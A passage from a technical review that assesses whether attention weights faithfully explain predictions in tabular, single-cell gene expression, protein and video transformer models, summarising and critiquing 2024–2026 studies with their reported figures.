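The voting rule does not apply to every tabular model either. TabICLv2 compresses each row into a single token before it compares rows. A vote based on its attention weights had an accuracy of 0.470, compared with 0.864 for the model itself. Averaging the final vectors of each class and choosing the nearest average gave 0.854. The model's predictions still depend on attention, because making it uniform in all twelve layers that compare rows lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points.

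*Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) describes a way to scale the attention each training row receives by a chosen factor, in every head and layer of TabPFN-3.5. The method is meant to let some rows count for more than others, but it could also be used to test single rows, because a factor of zero would hide a row completely. This resembles the additive variant of AtMan, so it would avoid the problem with negative scores, but it would still need one run per training row.

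### Random columns and SHAP

The evidence on attention between columns is weaker. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) generated a table with 1,500 training rows, two informative columns and six columns of random numbers. TabPFN v2 predicted the two classes well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.974. They then averaged the model's attention between columns over rows and heads, and compared the averages from four layers.

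At layer 3, most of the attention went to the label token. At layers 6 and 9, it spread over the features and then began to concentrate on the informative ones. By layer 12, the last, it was focused on the two informative columns. SHAP similarly gave large values to the two informative columns and negligible values to the random ones. Both methods ranked the first informative column above the second.

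The ranking held when Hu and Ghelichi widened the table to as many as 512 columns, with the two informative columns always receiving the most attention. They also describe the attention as sharp because its divergence from an even spread stayed above 0.2. That is a low threshold for a wide table, since the divergence would be ln 256, or about 5.5, if two of 512 columns shared all the attention equally.

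They then replaced some random columns with nonlinear transformations of the informative ones. Predictions stayed accurate, but the two columns with the most attention sometimes no longer included both informative ones. With eight columns replaced, one of the informative columns also dropped out of SHAP's top two.

#### Does the agreement show faithfulness?

The agreement between attention and SHAP rules out a gross failure, but it is weak evidence that the attention weights reflect how the model reached its prediction. The data alone could explain the agreement. Only two columns contain information about the label, so any accurate model has to use them. A method that ignored the model and measured how strongly each column was related to the label would probably choose the same two.

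Using the last layer raises another problem. TabPFN reads its output from the label token, so information that passes between feature tokens in layer 12 can no longer reach the prediction. Only the weights from the label tokens still matter there. The baseline heatmap has one row for each of the eight features and one for the label, so eight of its nine rows show weights that cannot affect the output.

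The information may also have moved in an earlier layer. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) trained simple linear models, called probes, to read quantities from TabPFN v2's internal vectors. For a table whose target was a·b + c, the probes could recover a, b, c and the answer from the answer token by layer 5. If TabPFN v2 handles classification in a similar way, attention at layer 12 may fall on columns whose values the answer token already contains. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

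Gupta and colleagues also see evidence that the model calculates the product a·b before the sum, but the order is uncertain because the probes could read the answer at layer 5, while the product became easy to read from the full set of tokens only at layer 6. When they fitted TabPFN separately to many tables with different linear rules, a single probe could not recover the coefficients. The model apparently represents them differently for each table, so a probe trained on one table may not work on another.

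#### Testing the same claim without attention weights

Other experiments confirm that TabPFN v2 largely ignores random columns. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* added seven shuffled columns for every real one in 42 datasets. The share of variance that TabPFN v2 explained fell by a median of 0.0014, compared with 0.0713 for TabDPT, which uses one token per row.

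The paper reports an experiment that weakened one column's messages by 10% in 128 artificial tables, where one column in ten was relevant. In the last layer, the relevant column's messages within the row being predicted had 2.3 times as much effect on that column's slope as an irrelevant column's messages had on its own, after adjustment for each column's observed association with the target. The paper explicitly does not treat concentrated attention as evidence of how the model works. The experiment gives better evidence than a heatmap would that TabPFN treats relevant columns differently, although it used only simple linear tasks.

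### What happens when a head is removed

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* compared attention weights with interventions on whole heads. It used the regression version of TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention between columns. The target was again a·b + c in one task and the square of the sum of all 50 columns in the other.

The study removed each head's output in turn and measured how much the prediction changed, in standard deviations (σ). It also computed each head's entropy, scaled from 0 (fully focused) to 1. The table gives each head's lowest entropy and largest effect, with the layer in brackets.

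| Head | Lowest entropy, a·b + c | Largest effect, a·b + c | Lowest entropy, 50 columns | Largest effect, 50 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 (layer 0) | 0.015σ (layer 13) | 0.22 (layer 0) | 0.023σ (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.61 (layer 0) | 0.016σ (layer 12) | 0.63 (layer 6) | 0.035σ (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.21 (layer 6) | 0.076σ (layer 0) | 0.21 (layer 6) | 0.074σ (layer 16) |

On the a·b + c task, heads 0 and 2 at layer 0 have equally focused attention, each with an entropy of 0.22. Removing head 2 has the largest effect in the experiment, while removing head 0 has almost none. A method that weights heads by focus, as LEAF-X does for speech, would treat the two as equally important. Head 2 is most focused at layer 6, but on both tasks its removal has a larger effect at another layer.

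The paper concludes that focused attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Its results support only the claim that focus is not sufficient. On the 50-column task, head 1 is less focused than head 0, with an entropy that is never below 0.63 at the layers shown, yet its largest effect is greater than head 0's.

The interventions did not always agree. In activation patching, the researchers changed the input, then copied one head's output from the original run into the altered run and measured how far the prediction moved back. On a·b + c, the three heads restored similar amounts, at most 0.228σ, 0.196σ and 0.228σ. Patching shows that a head's output can help restore a prediction, while removal shows how much the prediction depends on it. If other heads carry the same information, patching a head can have a large effect even when removing it has a small one.

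#### Which column is in which token?

The study also removed the output of attention between columns at one token at a time. This lowered a prediction of 4.12 by 37% at the token labelled a, 39% at b and only 1% at c. The study describes c as dispensable, which is surprising because c contributes as much variance to the target as the product does.

The intervention may explain part of this. It removes what a token receives from other columns but not what they receive from it, and c needs nothing from a or b. The labels a, b and c are also doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, TabPFN-2.5 turns three columns into seven: the originals, a transformed copy of each, and an extra "fingerprint" column. It then puts three consecutive columns into each token, so the three feature tokens cannot correspond to a, b and c. If the order stays the same, the first two tokens each contain a version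 of all three inputs, and the third contains only the fingerprint. We could then conclude nothing about c from a drop of 1%.

TabPFN v2 has a similar complication because it normally puts two columns into each token. A token's attention weight cannot show which of its two columns mattered, so a heatmap with one entry per column needs a way to separate their contributions.

### Leaving out a column

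Calculating Shapley values requires predictions from every subset of the columns, and TabPFN makes these unusually easy to obtain. It accepts tables with different numbers of columns, so a user can drop a column from both the labelled rows and the new row and run the model again. Alternatively, the user can keep the column and mark its values as missing.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) compares these options. Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN to explain other models, such as a random forest. For each subset of columns, they gave TabPFN the training rows with only those columns and replaced the labels with the random forest's predictions. TabPFN's output for a new row estimates the random forest's average prediction given the known columns. The Shapley formula combines these estimates into one value per column. These values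 are conditional because missing columns take values that fit the known ones. SHAPformer also fills in missing columns this way, which it learns by training with masked input.

The table shows the mean squared difference between the explained model's full prediction and the estimate for each subset. Lower is better, but even perfect estimates would have some error, because the missing columns leave uncertainty. All three TabPFN rows use the version 2.5 variant that was further trained on real data, without averaging over several runs.

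| Method | Abalone (7 columns) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Adult (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, column dropped | 1.138 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| TabPFN, missing only in the new row | 5.960 | 0.404 | 0.237 | 0.072 |
| TabPFN, missing in training rows too | 1.204 | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.032 |
| A separate random forest per subset | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Values drawn independently | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |

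Dropping the column works best for TabPFN on every dataset. Marking the value as missing only in the new row works badly, and on three of the four datasets it is worse than filling the gap with independently drawn values. Olsen and Christensen suspect that the artificial tables used to train TabPFN rarely had entire columns missing. Adding training rows with the same gaps helps a lot, but these rows must cover all the subsets within a limit of 50,000, which leaves few examples of each.

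Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse on datasets where it is not the best. That is fair for Adult but not for Wine, where TabPFN's error is almost twice that of the random forests. The model being explained on Wine is a random forest, whose predictions change in steps, and other tree-based models can imitate those steps more easily.

The main advantage is speed. Dropping columns took 35 seconds for Abalone and eight and a half minutes for Wine, while fitting the random forests for Wine took over nine hours. The comparison is loose, because TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the random forests on an ordinary processor. The number of subsets also still doubles with each extra column, which remains a problem. Adult, with 16,384 subsets, took almost eleven hours for 162 explained rows.

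The same procedure can explain TabPFN's own predictions if the real labels stay in the training rows. For each subset of columns, the result is the prediction TabPFN would make if the other columns did not exist. As with SHAPformer, correlated columns share the attribution.

Dropping a column can also be used to check attention manipulation. If each column had its own token, blocking all attention to that token in every row and layer would have nearly the same effect as dropping the column, apart from preprocessing. The effect of partial suppression, as in AtMan, could then be compared with the effect of dropping the column, which leaves a kind of input that TabPFN handles well.

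### Models that output attributions directly

Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, built the explanation into the model. ShapPFN, a small model in the style of TabPFN, produces a base value and one contribution per column, and adds them to get its class score. Training also penalises the contributions when they fail to match the model's output with some columns replaced by values from random rows, because adding up to the score does not by itself make them Shapley values.

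The R² between the contributions and KernelSHAP's values for the same model was 0.963, but only 0.179 without the extra penalty. An explanation took 0.06 seconds on average, against 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Sena and Azevedo compared ShapPFN with KernelSHAP only on tables with few columns, because KernelSHAP is too slow on wide ones. ShapPFN predicted as well as a similar small model without explanations (both had an area under the ROC curve of 0.848) but less well than TabPFN v2 (0.872).

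*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates attributions without access to the model being explained. It uses only the rows and the model's predictions for them. Fonseca and Stoyanovich trained it on artificial tables for which they could calculate Shapley values. On eleven real datasets, the correlation between its attributions and a random forest's SHAP values ranged from 0.098 to 0.897.

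The ExplainerPFN paper describes the method's attributions as true to the data rather than to the model. If two models make the same predictions from different columns, ExplainerPFN must give both the same explanation. Its best result, on a dataset of banknotes, is also relevant to the random-column study because it shows that a method can agree closely with SHAP without examining the model.

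## Gene expression and proteins: attention compared with laboratory results

Gene expression data form a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. Each entry counts the RNA molecules detected for that gene, which indicates how active the gene was. Biologists can switch off a gene in living cells and record which other genes change in activity. They can therefore compare attention between genes with experimental results, which is rarely possible for the columns of other tables.

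### A cell as a list of genes

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on tens of millions of human cells. In both models, each token stands for one gene. Geneformer turns a cell into an ordered list of genes. It divides each gene's activity by that gene's typical activity across the training data, then sorts the genes by the result, from highest to lowest (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*).

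Suppose gene A has 50 RNA molecules in a cell and typically has 100, while gene B has 6 and typically has 2. Dividing each count by its typical value gives 0.5 for A and 3 for B, so B comes first even though A has more molecules. This scaling moves genes that are very active in every cell towards the end of the list. A gene with no detected RNA gets no token. The newest version accepts 4,096 genes per cell, enough to fit the complete list for 93% of cells. scGPT gives the network each gene's measured activity instead of a rank.

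To train Geneformer, the developers hide some of the genes in each cell, and the model learns to identify them from the others.

### Why attention looked like regulation

Some genes control others, many of them through transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off. A gene regulatory network is a map of these links. To identify a hidden gene, a model has to use the genes that are most informative about it, and the gene's regulator is probably one of them.

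Chen and colleagues, who develop Geneformer, write that this training gives the model "a generalizable understanding of gene network dynamics". *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) notes that the original papers on Geneformer and scGPT both present gene networks derived from attention as a key application. Reviews still repeat the idea. *Foundation models in omics research* (2026) credits Geneformer with encoding hierarchies of gene interactions in its attention patterns, and *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* (2026) says both models use attention to infer regulation. *A Comprehensive Comparative Analysis of Sequence‐Based Deep Learning Models for Single‐Cell Genomics* (2026) finds plausible attention patterns in models that read DNA sequences, but cautions that they do not directly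 prove a mechanism.

Extracting a network from attention takes little work. *scPRINT* (2025), which introduces a rival model, averages all of Geneformer's heads in each cell and then averages over cells. Because inactive genes have no token, it first places each cell's weights in a grid that covers every gene.

However, a gene can help a model predict another gene without regulating it. If gene C switches on both A and B, so that A and B are always active together, a model can use B to predict a hidden A, even though neither controls the other and switching off B would leave A unchanged. Even when one gene does regulate another, the target can be as useful for predicting the regulator as the regulator is for predicting the target, so attention does not necessarily show which gene controls the other.

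### Attention against switched-off genes

Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer's attention reflects gene regulation, using published experiments on K562, a line of leukaemia cells, in which CRISPR interference suppressed one gene at a time. For each of 280 suppressed genes, Kendiukhov measured the attention between that gene and about 2,000 others in untreated cells. If attention reflects regulation, it should be higher for the genes whose expression changed when the first gene was suppressed.

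The score is again the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), here the chance that an affected gene has a higher attention value than an unaffected one. Suppose two affected genes have values of 0.9 and 0.4, and two unaffected genes have 0.6 and 0.1. The affected gene has the higher value in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random values would give 0.5 on average.

Kendiukhov compared attention with plain correlation, which measures how closely the activity of two genes rises and falls together across cells. The comparison also included properties of the possible target gene alone, such as its variance. The table adds results for RPE1, a retinal cell line, and for K562 experiments that activated genes instead of suppressing them.

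| Score | K562, genes suppressed | K562, genes activated | RPE1, genes suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.55 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.65 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the target gene | 0.881 | – | 0.866 |
| Three gene-level features combined | 0.895 | – | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to the three features | −0.0004 | – | +0.0001 |

The K562 figures for attention come from layer 13 of Geneformer's 18, counting from zero. Kendiukhov had chosen this layer in advance using brain data. The RPE1 figure comes from layer 15.

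In the main K562 test, attention from a model trained on millions of cells predicts which genes respond to the suppression of another gene no better than a simple correlation calculated from the test cells. Ranking genes by their variance does much better than either, although the ranking is the same whichever gene was suppressed. This works because some genes, such as those that react to stress, respond to almost any disturbance. Changes in very active genes are probably also easier to detect statistically.

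### What attention adds to the properties of single genes

An attention score that is weak by itself could still add information to other measures. To test this, Kendiukhov trained a simple classifier to recognise affected genes from their average activity, variance and the share of cells in which they were not detected. Adding attention lowered the AUROC by 0.0004 on suppressed genes that the classifier had not seen. The test used 559,720 pairs of genes, enough to detect a gain of 0.005. More flexible classifiers and stricter splits of the data gave nearly the same result.

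Another test paired each affected gene with five unaffected genes of similar activity and variance. Attention still reached an AUROC of 0.609 on these matched sets, compared with 0.574 for correlation, but again it added nothing to the classifier. These results are hard to reconcile, possibly because the AUROC ranks targets separately for each suppressed gene, while the classifier pools all pairs. If attention values have a different scale for each suppressed gene, pooling could hide a weak but real signal. In RPE1, though, attention fell to 0.568 after matching, so any such signal is small.

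Attention also agrees with TRRUST, a database of known regulators and their targets, but much of this agreement remains when the genes are paired incorrectly. On the K562 data, attention scored 0.66 against TRRUST. When Kendiukhov shuffled the database so that each gene kept its number of links but got different partners, attention still scored 0.63. Some genes probably receive a lot of attention from most other genes, just as some audio tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni received attention regardless of the question. If so, using attention to list a target's likely regulators would give similar lists for every target.

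The results in the paper's supplement show that attention overlaps mainly with the activity and variance of each gene, not with co-expression, meaning that genes are active together. The paper's title attributes the patterns to co-expression. When Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between each pair of genes, attention kept 97% of its association with known regulatory pairs. Controlling for properties of the single genes removed about 76% of attention's above-chance score.

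### Disabling the "regulatory" heads

Averaging over heads could hide a few that specialise in regulation. Geneformer has 324 heads, and Kendiukhov ranked them by how well their attention matched TRRUST. The best five scored between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the average head, so a researcher might well call them regulatory heads. Kendiukhov disabled different sets of heads and repeated the comparison with the suppressed genes in K562.

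| Heads disabled | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 that best match TRRUST | 0.704 |
| 20 that best match TRRUST | 0.703 |
| 50 that best match TRRUST | 0.701 |
| 5 that match TRRUST worst | 0.706 |
| 10 random heads | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| 50 random heads | 0.704 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.704 |

Disabling the 50 most "regulatory" attention heads makes no significant difference, while disabling 20 random heads does. In the LessWrong post *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov describes the heads that best match known regulation as the most dispensable for the model's computation.

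The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Disabling 50 random heads had almost no effect, so the drop after disabling 20 may depend on which heads were sampled. All the differences are also smaller than 0.01.

The design may have a more basic flaw. Disabling every head in layer 14 left the AUROC unchanged to four decimal places, as did removing the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15, although removing the one in layer 8 lowered it by 0.005. This would happen if Kendiukhov took the attention scores from layer 13, the main layer in the study, because later parts of a network cannot affect earlier ones. Attention matches TRRUST best at layer 15, so many of the "regulatory" heads may come too late in the network to influence the result.

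The test also measures how well the remaining attention predicts the experiments, not how well the model does its own task. Kendiukhov found that replacing attention with equal weights in the heads that matched TRRUST changed the model's output 23 times as much as doing the same in an equal number of random heads. Kendiukhov cites this as evidence that the interventions worked, but it also contradicts the claim that these heads are dispensable.

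The experiment still shows the risk of naming heads after patterns they resemble. A head's match with a database is not enough to establish whether the model uses the head to represent regulation, or to predict the effect of disabling it. The interventions suggest that the "regulatory" heads are important for Geneformer's output, but they don't show what those heads do.

### Results in favour of attention

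Attention clearly predicts better than correlation in RPE1, scoring 0.748 against 0.658 across more than 1,100 suppressed genes. Kendiukhov attributes this to attention being a better proxy for the properties of single genes, since adding attention to those properties raises the score by only 0.0001. The result also depends on which target genes the test includes. For 418 suppressed genes, attention apparently scored 0.024 lower than correlation with 3,309 targets, but 0.168 higher with only the 2,000 most variable ones.

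For K562, the paper reports an average advantage of 0.060 for attention, with a 95% interval from 0.040 to 0.080, but does not name the layer used. This seems to contradict the tie at layer 13, where the AUROCs are 0.704 and 0.703. At layer 15, which a separate selection procedure identified as the best, the advantage is 0.040. An advantage of 0.060 would require an AUROC of about 0.763, but the paper's profile of all 18 layers peaks at about 0.74. The interval must therefore come from some other calculation, and it is poor evidence for attention while that calculation is unknown. The advantage at layer 15 is better documented but small, and attention did better than correlation for only 161 of the 280 suppressed genes. In the experiments that activated genes, attention did worse than correlation.

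Kendiukhov also proposes Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI), a way to recover more regulatory links. If one gene controls another in only one of ten equally common cell types, averaging over all cells reduces the signal to a tenth. CSSI groups cells with similar states, scores each pair of genes within each group, and combines the scores, for example by keeping the highest.

The paper reports that separating cell states improves recovery by up to 1.85 times on brain data. The supplement gives the same figure for artificial data, where F1 rose from 0.486 to 0.900. According to its description, the method computes correlations within each group, so at least part of the evidence does not concern attention. On real attention matrices from 497 brain cells, the largest gain was 0.060, at layer 8, where AUROC rose from 0.529 to 0.590. Layer 13, which already had the best score (0.694),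 did not improve. Separating cell states makes biological sense, but these results do not show that it nearly doubles what attention can recover.

The choice of cells may also have put attention at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues excluded cancer cells and immortalised cell lines from Geneformer's newest training data because mutations can change what genes do. K562 is a cancer line and RPE1 is an immortalised one, so Geneformer may represent them less well than normal cells. Correlation is calculated only from the test cells, so it doesn't have this problem. Kendiukhov also tested normal T cells and neurons grown from stem cells, but with only seven suppressed genes each, too few for a firm result.

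No known method reliably recovers regulatory links at this scale, so it is unclear whether the tests would detect one that did. In one comparison on brain tissue, attention scored 0.524 against known links, while two dedicated methods, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, scored 0.523 and 0.526. Attention's poor results may therefore be partly due to the reference data. The main experiments with suppressed genes also used only Geneformer's attention, so they provide weaker evidence about scGPT.

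### Explaining a model and discovering biology

Kendiukhov's main test is whether attention can predict what happens in a cell. An explanation of Geneformer should instead show which genes the model used for its prediction, and these can differ from the genes that affect the predicted gene in the cell. In the example with A, B and C, the model may identify a hidden A mainly from B. An attention map linking A to B would then be faithful to the model, even though suppressing B has no effect on A in the cell.

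A test of faithfulness would remove B from the input and measure how much the probability of A falls. Kendiukhov's analyses do not include this test, so they do not settle whether attention explains Geneformer's predictions, though they give strong reasons not to read it as a map of gene regulation. The earlier dispute over attention as explanation concerned only the model, but a gene network derived from attention must also describe the cell accurately.

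A model can also lead to a discovery without anyone reading its attention. In an interview in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's lead developer describes simulating changes to genes in the model. This pointed to a transcription factor in heart muscle cells, and laboratory experiments confirmed that the cells need it to contract properly. Chen and colleagues report that the largest Geneformer can distinguish genes controlled by NOTCH1 from other genes without further training. The network's internal vectors may therefore contain regulatory information that average attention weights do not show.

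In a later paper, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for such information directly with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors down into many separate features. In Geneformer, 52.4% of the 82,525 features matched known groups of genes, such as those involved in cell division. Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-matched features one at a time. Switching off the typical feature affected predictions for genes in its own group 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes.

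These features therefore help to explain what the model computes, but they were much less useful for finding gene regulation. When experiments suppressed a transcription factor, the features responded specifically to its known targets for only 3 of 48 factors. Training the autoencoders on cells from several tissues raised this to 5. Geneformer may have learned little about regulation, which could partly explain why its attention doesn't reveal it.

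### Protein function and known active sites

With proteins, researchers can compare an explanation more closely with established facts. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, and a protein language model uses one token for each residue. Databases such as UniProt record which residues take part in a chemical reaction, bind another molecule or lie inside a cell membrane.

Wenzel, Grüner and Strodthoff (2024), in *Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction*, explained ProtBert, a model with 30 layers of 16 heads. They trained it further to choose among about 5,000 labels for a protein's function or location and, as a separate task, to assign an enzyme to one of six classes. They calculated attributions with integrated gradients, first for the residues in the input and then separately for each head.

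The second step does not use attention weights. As the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the real protein, the output of every head changes with it. If F is the model's score for a class and z is a head's output vector at one residue, the head's relevance there is

relevance = Σ_d ∫ (∂F/∂z_d) dz_d

The integral adds up the effect of each small change in z along the path, and the sum runs over all entries of the vector. The method thus accounts for the values a head passes on, which attention weights alone leave out. It also separates the head's contribution from that of the skip connection.

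Wenzel and colleagues then correlated the relevance of each residue with the database annotations and tested whether the correlations were positive across many proteins. For the input residues, the results depended on the task:

| Prediction | Known sites that matched the relevance map |
|---|---|
| Located in a membrane | Stretches inside the membrane |
| Catalytic activity | None |
| Binding | None |
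| Enzyme class | Active and binding sites in five of six classes |

The gaps are hard to interpret because the function task had fewer proteins with annotated residues than the enzyme task. Within the network, some heads matched active sites when the model predicted catalytic activity, although the input map had not. For the label "binding", no head with positive relevance matched the known binding sites. Some of these heads instead matched stretches inside the membrane, so the model may recognise such proteins by something other than their binding sites.

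Agreement with the database is a form of plausibility, judged against experimental knowledge rather than by a person. Wenzel and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing residues with alanine, a small amino acid that biologists substitute in laboratory experiments to find which residues matter. The table shows how accurately the model classified enzymes after these replacements.

| Residues replaced | Most relevant first | Random |
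|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.98% | 98.98% |
| 8 | 98.28% | 98.95% |
| 32 | 95.25% | 98.09% |
| 64 | 86.77% | 92.96% |

Removing the residues ranked as relevant affects predictions more than removing random ones, so the map is at least partly faithful. But ProtBert is still right for 98% of proteins after the eight highest-ranked residues are removed. An enzyme usually has only a few residues in its active site, and replacing one of them can destroy its function in a real cell. ProtBert can apparently recognise the type of enzyme from the rest of the chain. Here too, the model's prediction and the protein's function depend on different things.

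Wenzel and colleagues also checked whether the matches depend on what the model has learned. They shuffled the weights within each layer and used the membrane label to look for matching heads again. Only 3.6% of the heads that matched in either the trained or the shuffled model matched in both. The overlap was 43% between the trained model and a version without the extra training on protein function. The method is therefore sensitive to the learned weights, and much of what it finds was present before that extra training.

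The results inside the network have two weaknesses. First, they mainly show statistical significance, and with several hundred proteins even a weak correlation can be significant, so a head that passes the test may still give a poor map for any single protein. Second, the comparison assumes that a position deep in the network still represents the residue at the same place in the chain, although each layer mixes information between positions. Wenzel and colleagues themselves warn that this mixing makes it difficult to infer relations between residues from the queries, keys and values. Inferring such relations is the protein equivalent of reading a gene network from attention.

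## Video and graphs: tokens with positions in space, time or a network

A video token has a position in the picture and in time, and a graph node has a position among its connections. An explanation of a video should therefore show where and when the evidence appeared. For a graph, it should show the routes by which distant nodes affected the result.

### Patches over several frames

The simplest video transformers divide every frame into patches, as image models do. At 196 patches per frame, eight frames give 1,568 tokens. ViViT, a video transformer from Google, uses larger tokens called tubelets, each covering the same patch in several consecutive frames. *Emoception* (2026) explains ViViT models that detect changes in a player's arousal from game footage. It combines attention with gradients and copies the result for each time slice to every frame in that slice. Frames that share a tubelet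 therefore get the same heatmap.

With joint attention, each patch attends to all patches in all frames. For eight frames, that makes 1,569 weights per patch, including the CLS token. Other models separate attention over time and space to save computation. A patch first attends to the same position in the other frames and then to the other patches in its own frame, which takes 206 weights.

The choice affects what a map can show. When attention stays within a frame, the softmax makes the weights in each frame sum to one, however important the frame is, so the weights can show which positions matter but not which frames. Weights between frames compare the same position at different times, which works poorly for a ball that flies across the picture. Joint attention avoids both problems but takes more computation. *SteerSeg* (2026), which uses attention rollout to find objects in videos, processes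 either 16 frames independently or 8 frames together, and merges tokens in the joint version to reduce the computation.

Adding up the relevance in each frame of a joint map gives the "when", and comparing patches within a frame gives the "where". Suppose two frames have three patches each, with relevance (0.1, 0.1, 0) in the first and (0, 0.7, 0.1) in the second. The frame totals are 0.2 and 0.8, so the second frame mattered more, and its middle patch was the most relevant.

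### Frames that repeat each other

Neighbouring frames often have nearly the same content, so removing single tokens works even less well than on images. If a tennis racket appears in eight frames, removing even one whole frame may leave the prediction unchanged. AtMan suppresses similar tokens together, which could remove the racket from all frames at once, but the result would no longer show when the racket mattered. In a static scene, there may be no particular moment when it mattered, because any frame would have been enough.

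Shapley values should work better, since two interchangeable frames should get equal values. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) calculated Shapley values for models that answer questions about videos and found that frames with extremely similar content could get very different values. This may be due to estimation error, or the models may treat frames differently depending on their position in the sequence. The frames also had much smaller values than the words of the questions and answers.

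### Reading the last layer of a video transformer

*STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024) presents spatio-temporal attention attribution, a method that uses only attention weights. It averages the last layer's weights over heads. The resulting patch values give the "where" maps, and averaging them within each frame gives the "when" profile.

The raw maps flickered from frame to frame and spread over the whole picture. Wang and Liu therefore made an enhanced version, which sets to zero any value less than one standard deviation above its frame's mean. For display, they rescale each frame's values to run from 0 to 1. This makes the brightest patch in an irrelevant frame look as important as the brightest patch in the decisive one, so a viewer has to use the separate profile to see which frames matter.

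They tested STAA on TimeSformer, a video transformer from Meta, with 12,000 clips from Kinetics-400, a collection of 400 kinds of human action.

| Method | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (eight time segments) | 0.769 | −0.535 | 5.59 |
| LIME (single frames) | 0.525 | −0.411 | 46.83 |
| STAA, raw | 0.190 | 0.496 | 0.16 |
| STAA, enhanced | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.16 |

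The speed advantage is clear, but the faithfulness scores are much harder to interpret. Wang and Liu masked 70% of the regions that a method marked as important and defined the score as

faithfulness = 1 − average |prediction before masking − prediction after masking|

with predictions rescaled to between 0 and 1. This score is high when masking changes little, but the paper's text treats a high score as a sign of a large change. Taken literally, the formula makes raw attention the most faithful method in the table, with an average change of 0.81, and enhanced STAA the least faithful, with 0.156. If the formula contains a slip, the published ranking may be right. The filter could also have affected the score. It sets most patches to zero, and masking 70% of the remaining ones would remove far less of the video.

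Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the share of the video masked and the fall in the predicted probability. Masking more of the video usually lowers the probability whatever the order, so even a random ranking might score well above zero. The table has no random baseline. The negative scores for SHAP and LIME are strange, since they mean the predicted probability tended to rise as more of the supposedly important content was masked. LIME also explained a different model, an image transformer that classifies single frames. The study shows that STAA is fast but provides little evidence that it is faithful.

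### Testing "when" and "where" separately

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) used a better test, but on VideoMamba, which is not a transformer. VideoMamba processes tokens in order and keeps a running summary instead of attending to earlier tokens. READ calculates how much of each token's contribution remains in the summary that reaches the classifier.

The researchers inserted and deleted content in order of relevance, using whole frames to test "when" and patches to test "where". The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. Two controls don't use the model; one ranks content at random and the other favours the centre. The results below are for the small version of VideoMamba on Kinetics-400 and on COIN, a set of instructional videos.

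| Method | When, Kinetics-400 | Where, Kinetics-400 | When, COIN | Where, COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.024 | −0.029 | −0.018 | −0.032 |
| Centre | −0.010 | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.009 |
| LayerCAM | 0.049 | 0.241 | 0.063 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.074 | 0.236 | 0.138 | 0.250 |
| MambaLRP (relevance propagation) | 0.139 | 0.536 | 0.253 | 0.564 |
| READ | 0.144 | 0.433 | 0.298 | 0.467 |

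Relevance propagation is clearly better than READ at finding the right places, but slightly worse at finding the right moments. All the methods except the two controls score lower on moments than on places, perhaps because neighbouring frames can replace each other.

The frames that an explanation ranks highest can also reflect the design of the network. On Kinetics-400, LayerCAM ranked the first of 16 frames highest in 86.7% of clips, relevance propagation in 67.0% and READ in 28.0%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. VideoMamba processes the video backwards in one of its passes, so the first frame comes just before the point where the classifier takes the summary. COIN also includes the time of each step in a procedure. READ's highest-ranked frame fell within the annotated step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on model size, but random rankings reached 44% to 52%.

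### Blocking attention in video language models

Altering attention gives stronger evidence than reading it. In *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025) blocked attention between frames, within frames, or from the text to the video in four language models that accept video. They then measured accuracy on three sets of questions.

Blocking attention between or within frames in every layer lowered accuracy only slightly. Preventing the text from attending to the video lowered it much more, although the models kept 48% to 70% of their normal scores, presumably through general knowledge and guessing. When the researchers blocked the text's attention to the video only in the last 40% of layers, accuracy hardly changed. A last-layer attention map for such a model would therefore show weights that barely affect the answer, as in the later layers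 of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

Attention between frames may still be important. *Map the Flow* (2025) also disabled it and found that the question's attention maps then looked alike for every frame. Normally, the maps for a word such as "first" or "left" highlighted the frames where the relevant change happened. This evidence consists only of examples, but they involve questions about time and movement. Accuracy over a whole benchmark can hide such an effect if many questions need only one frame or no video at all.

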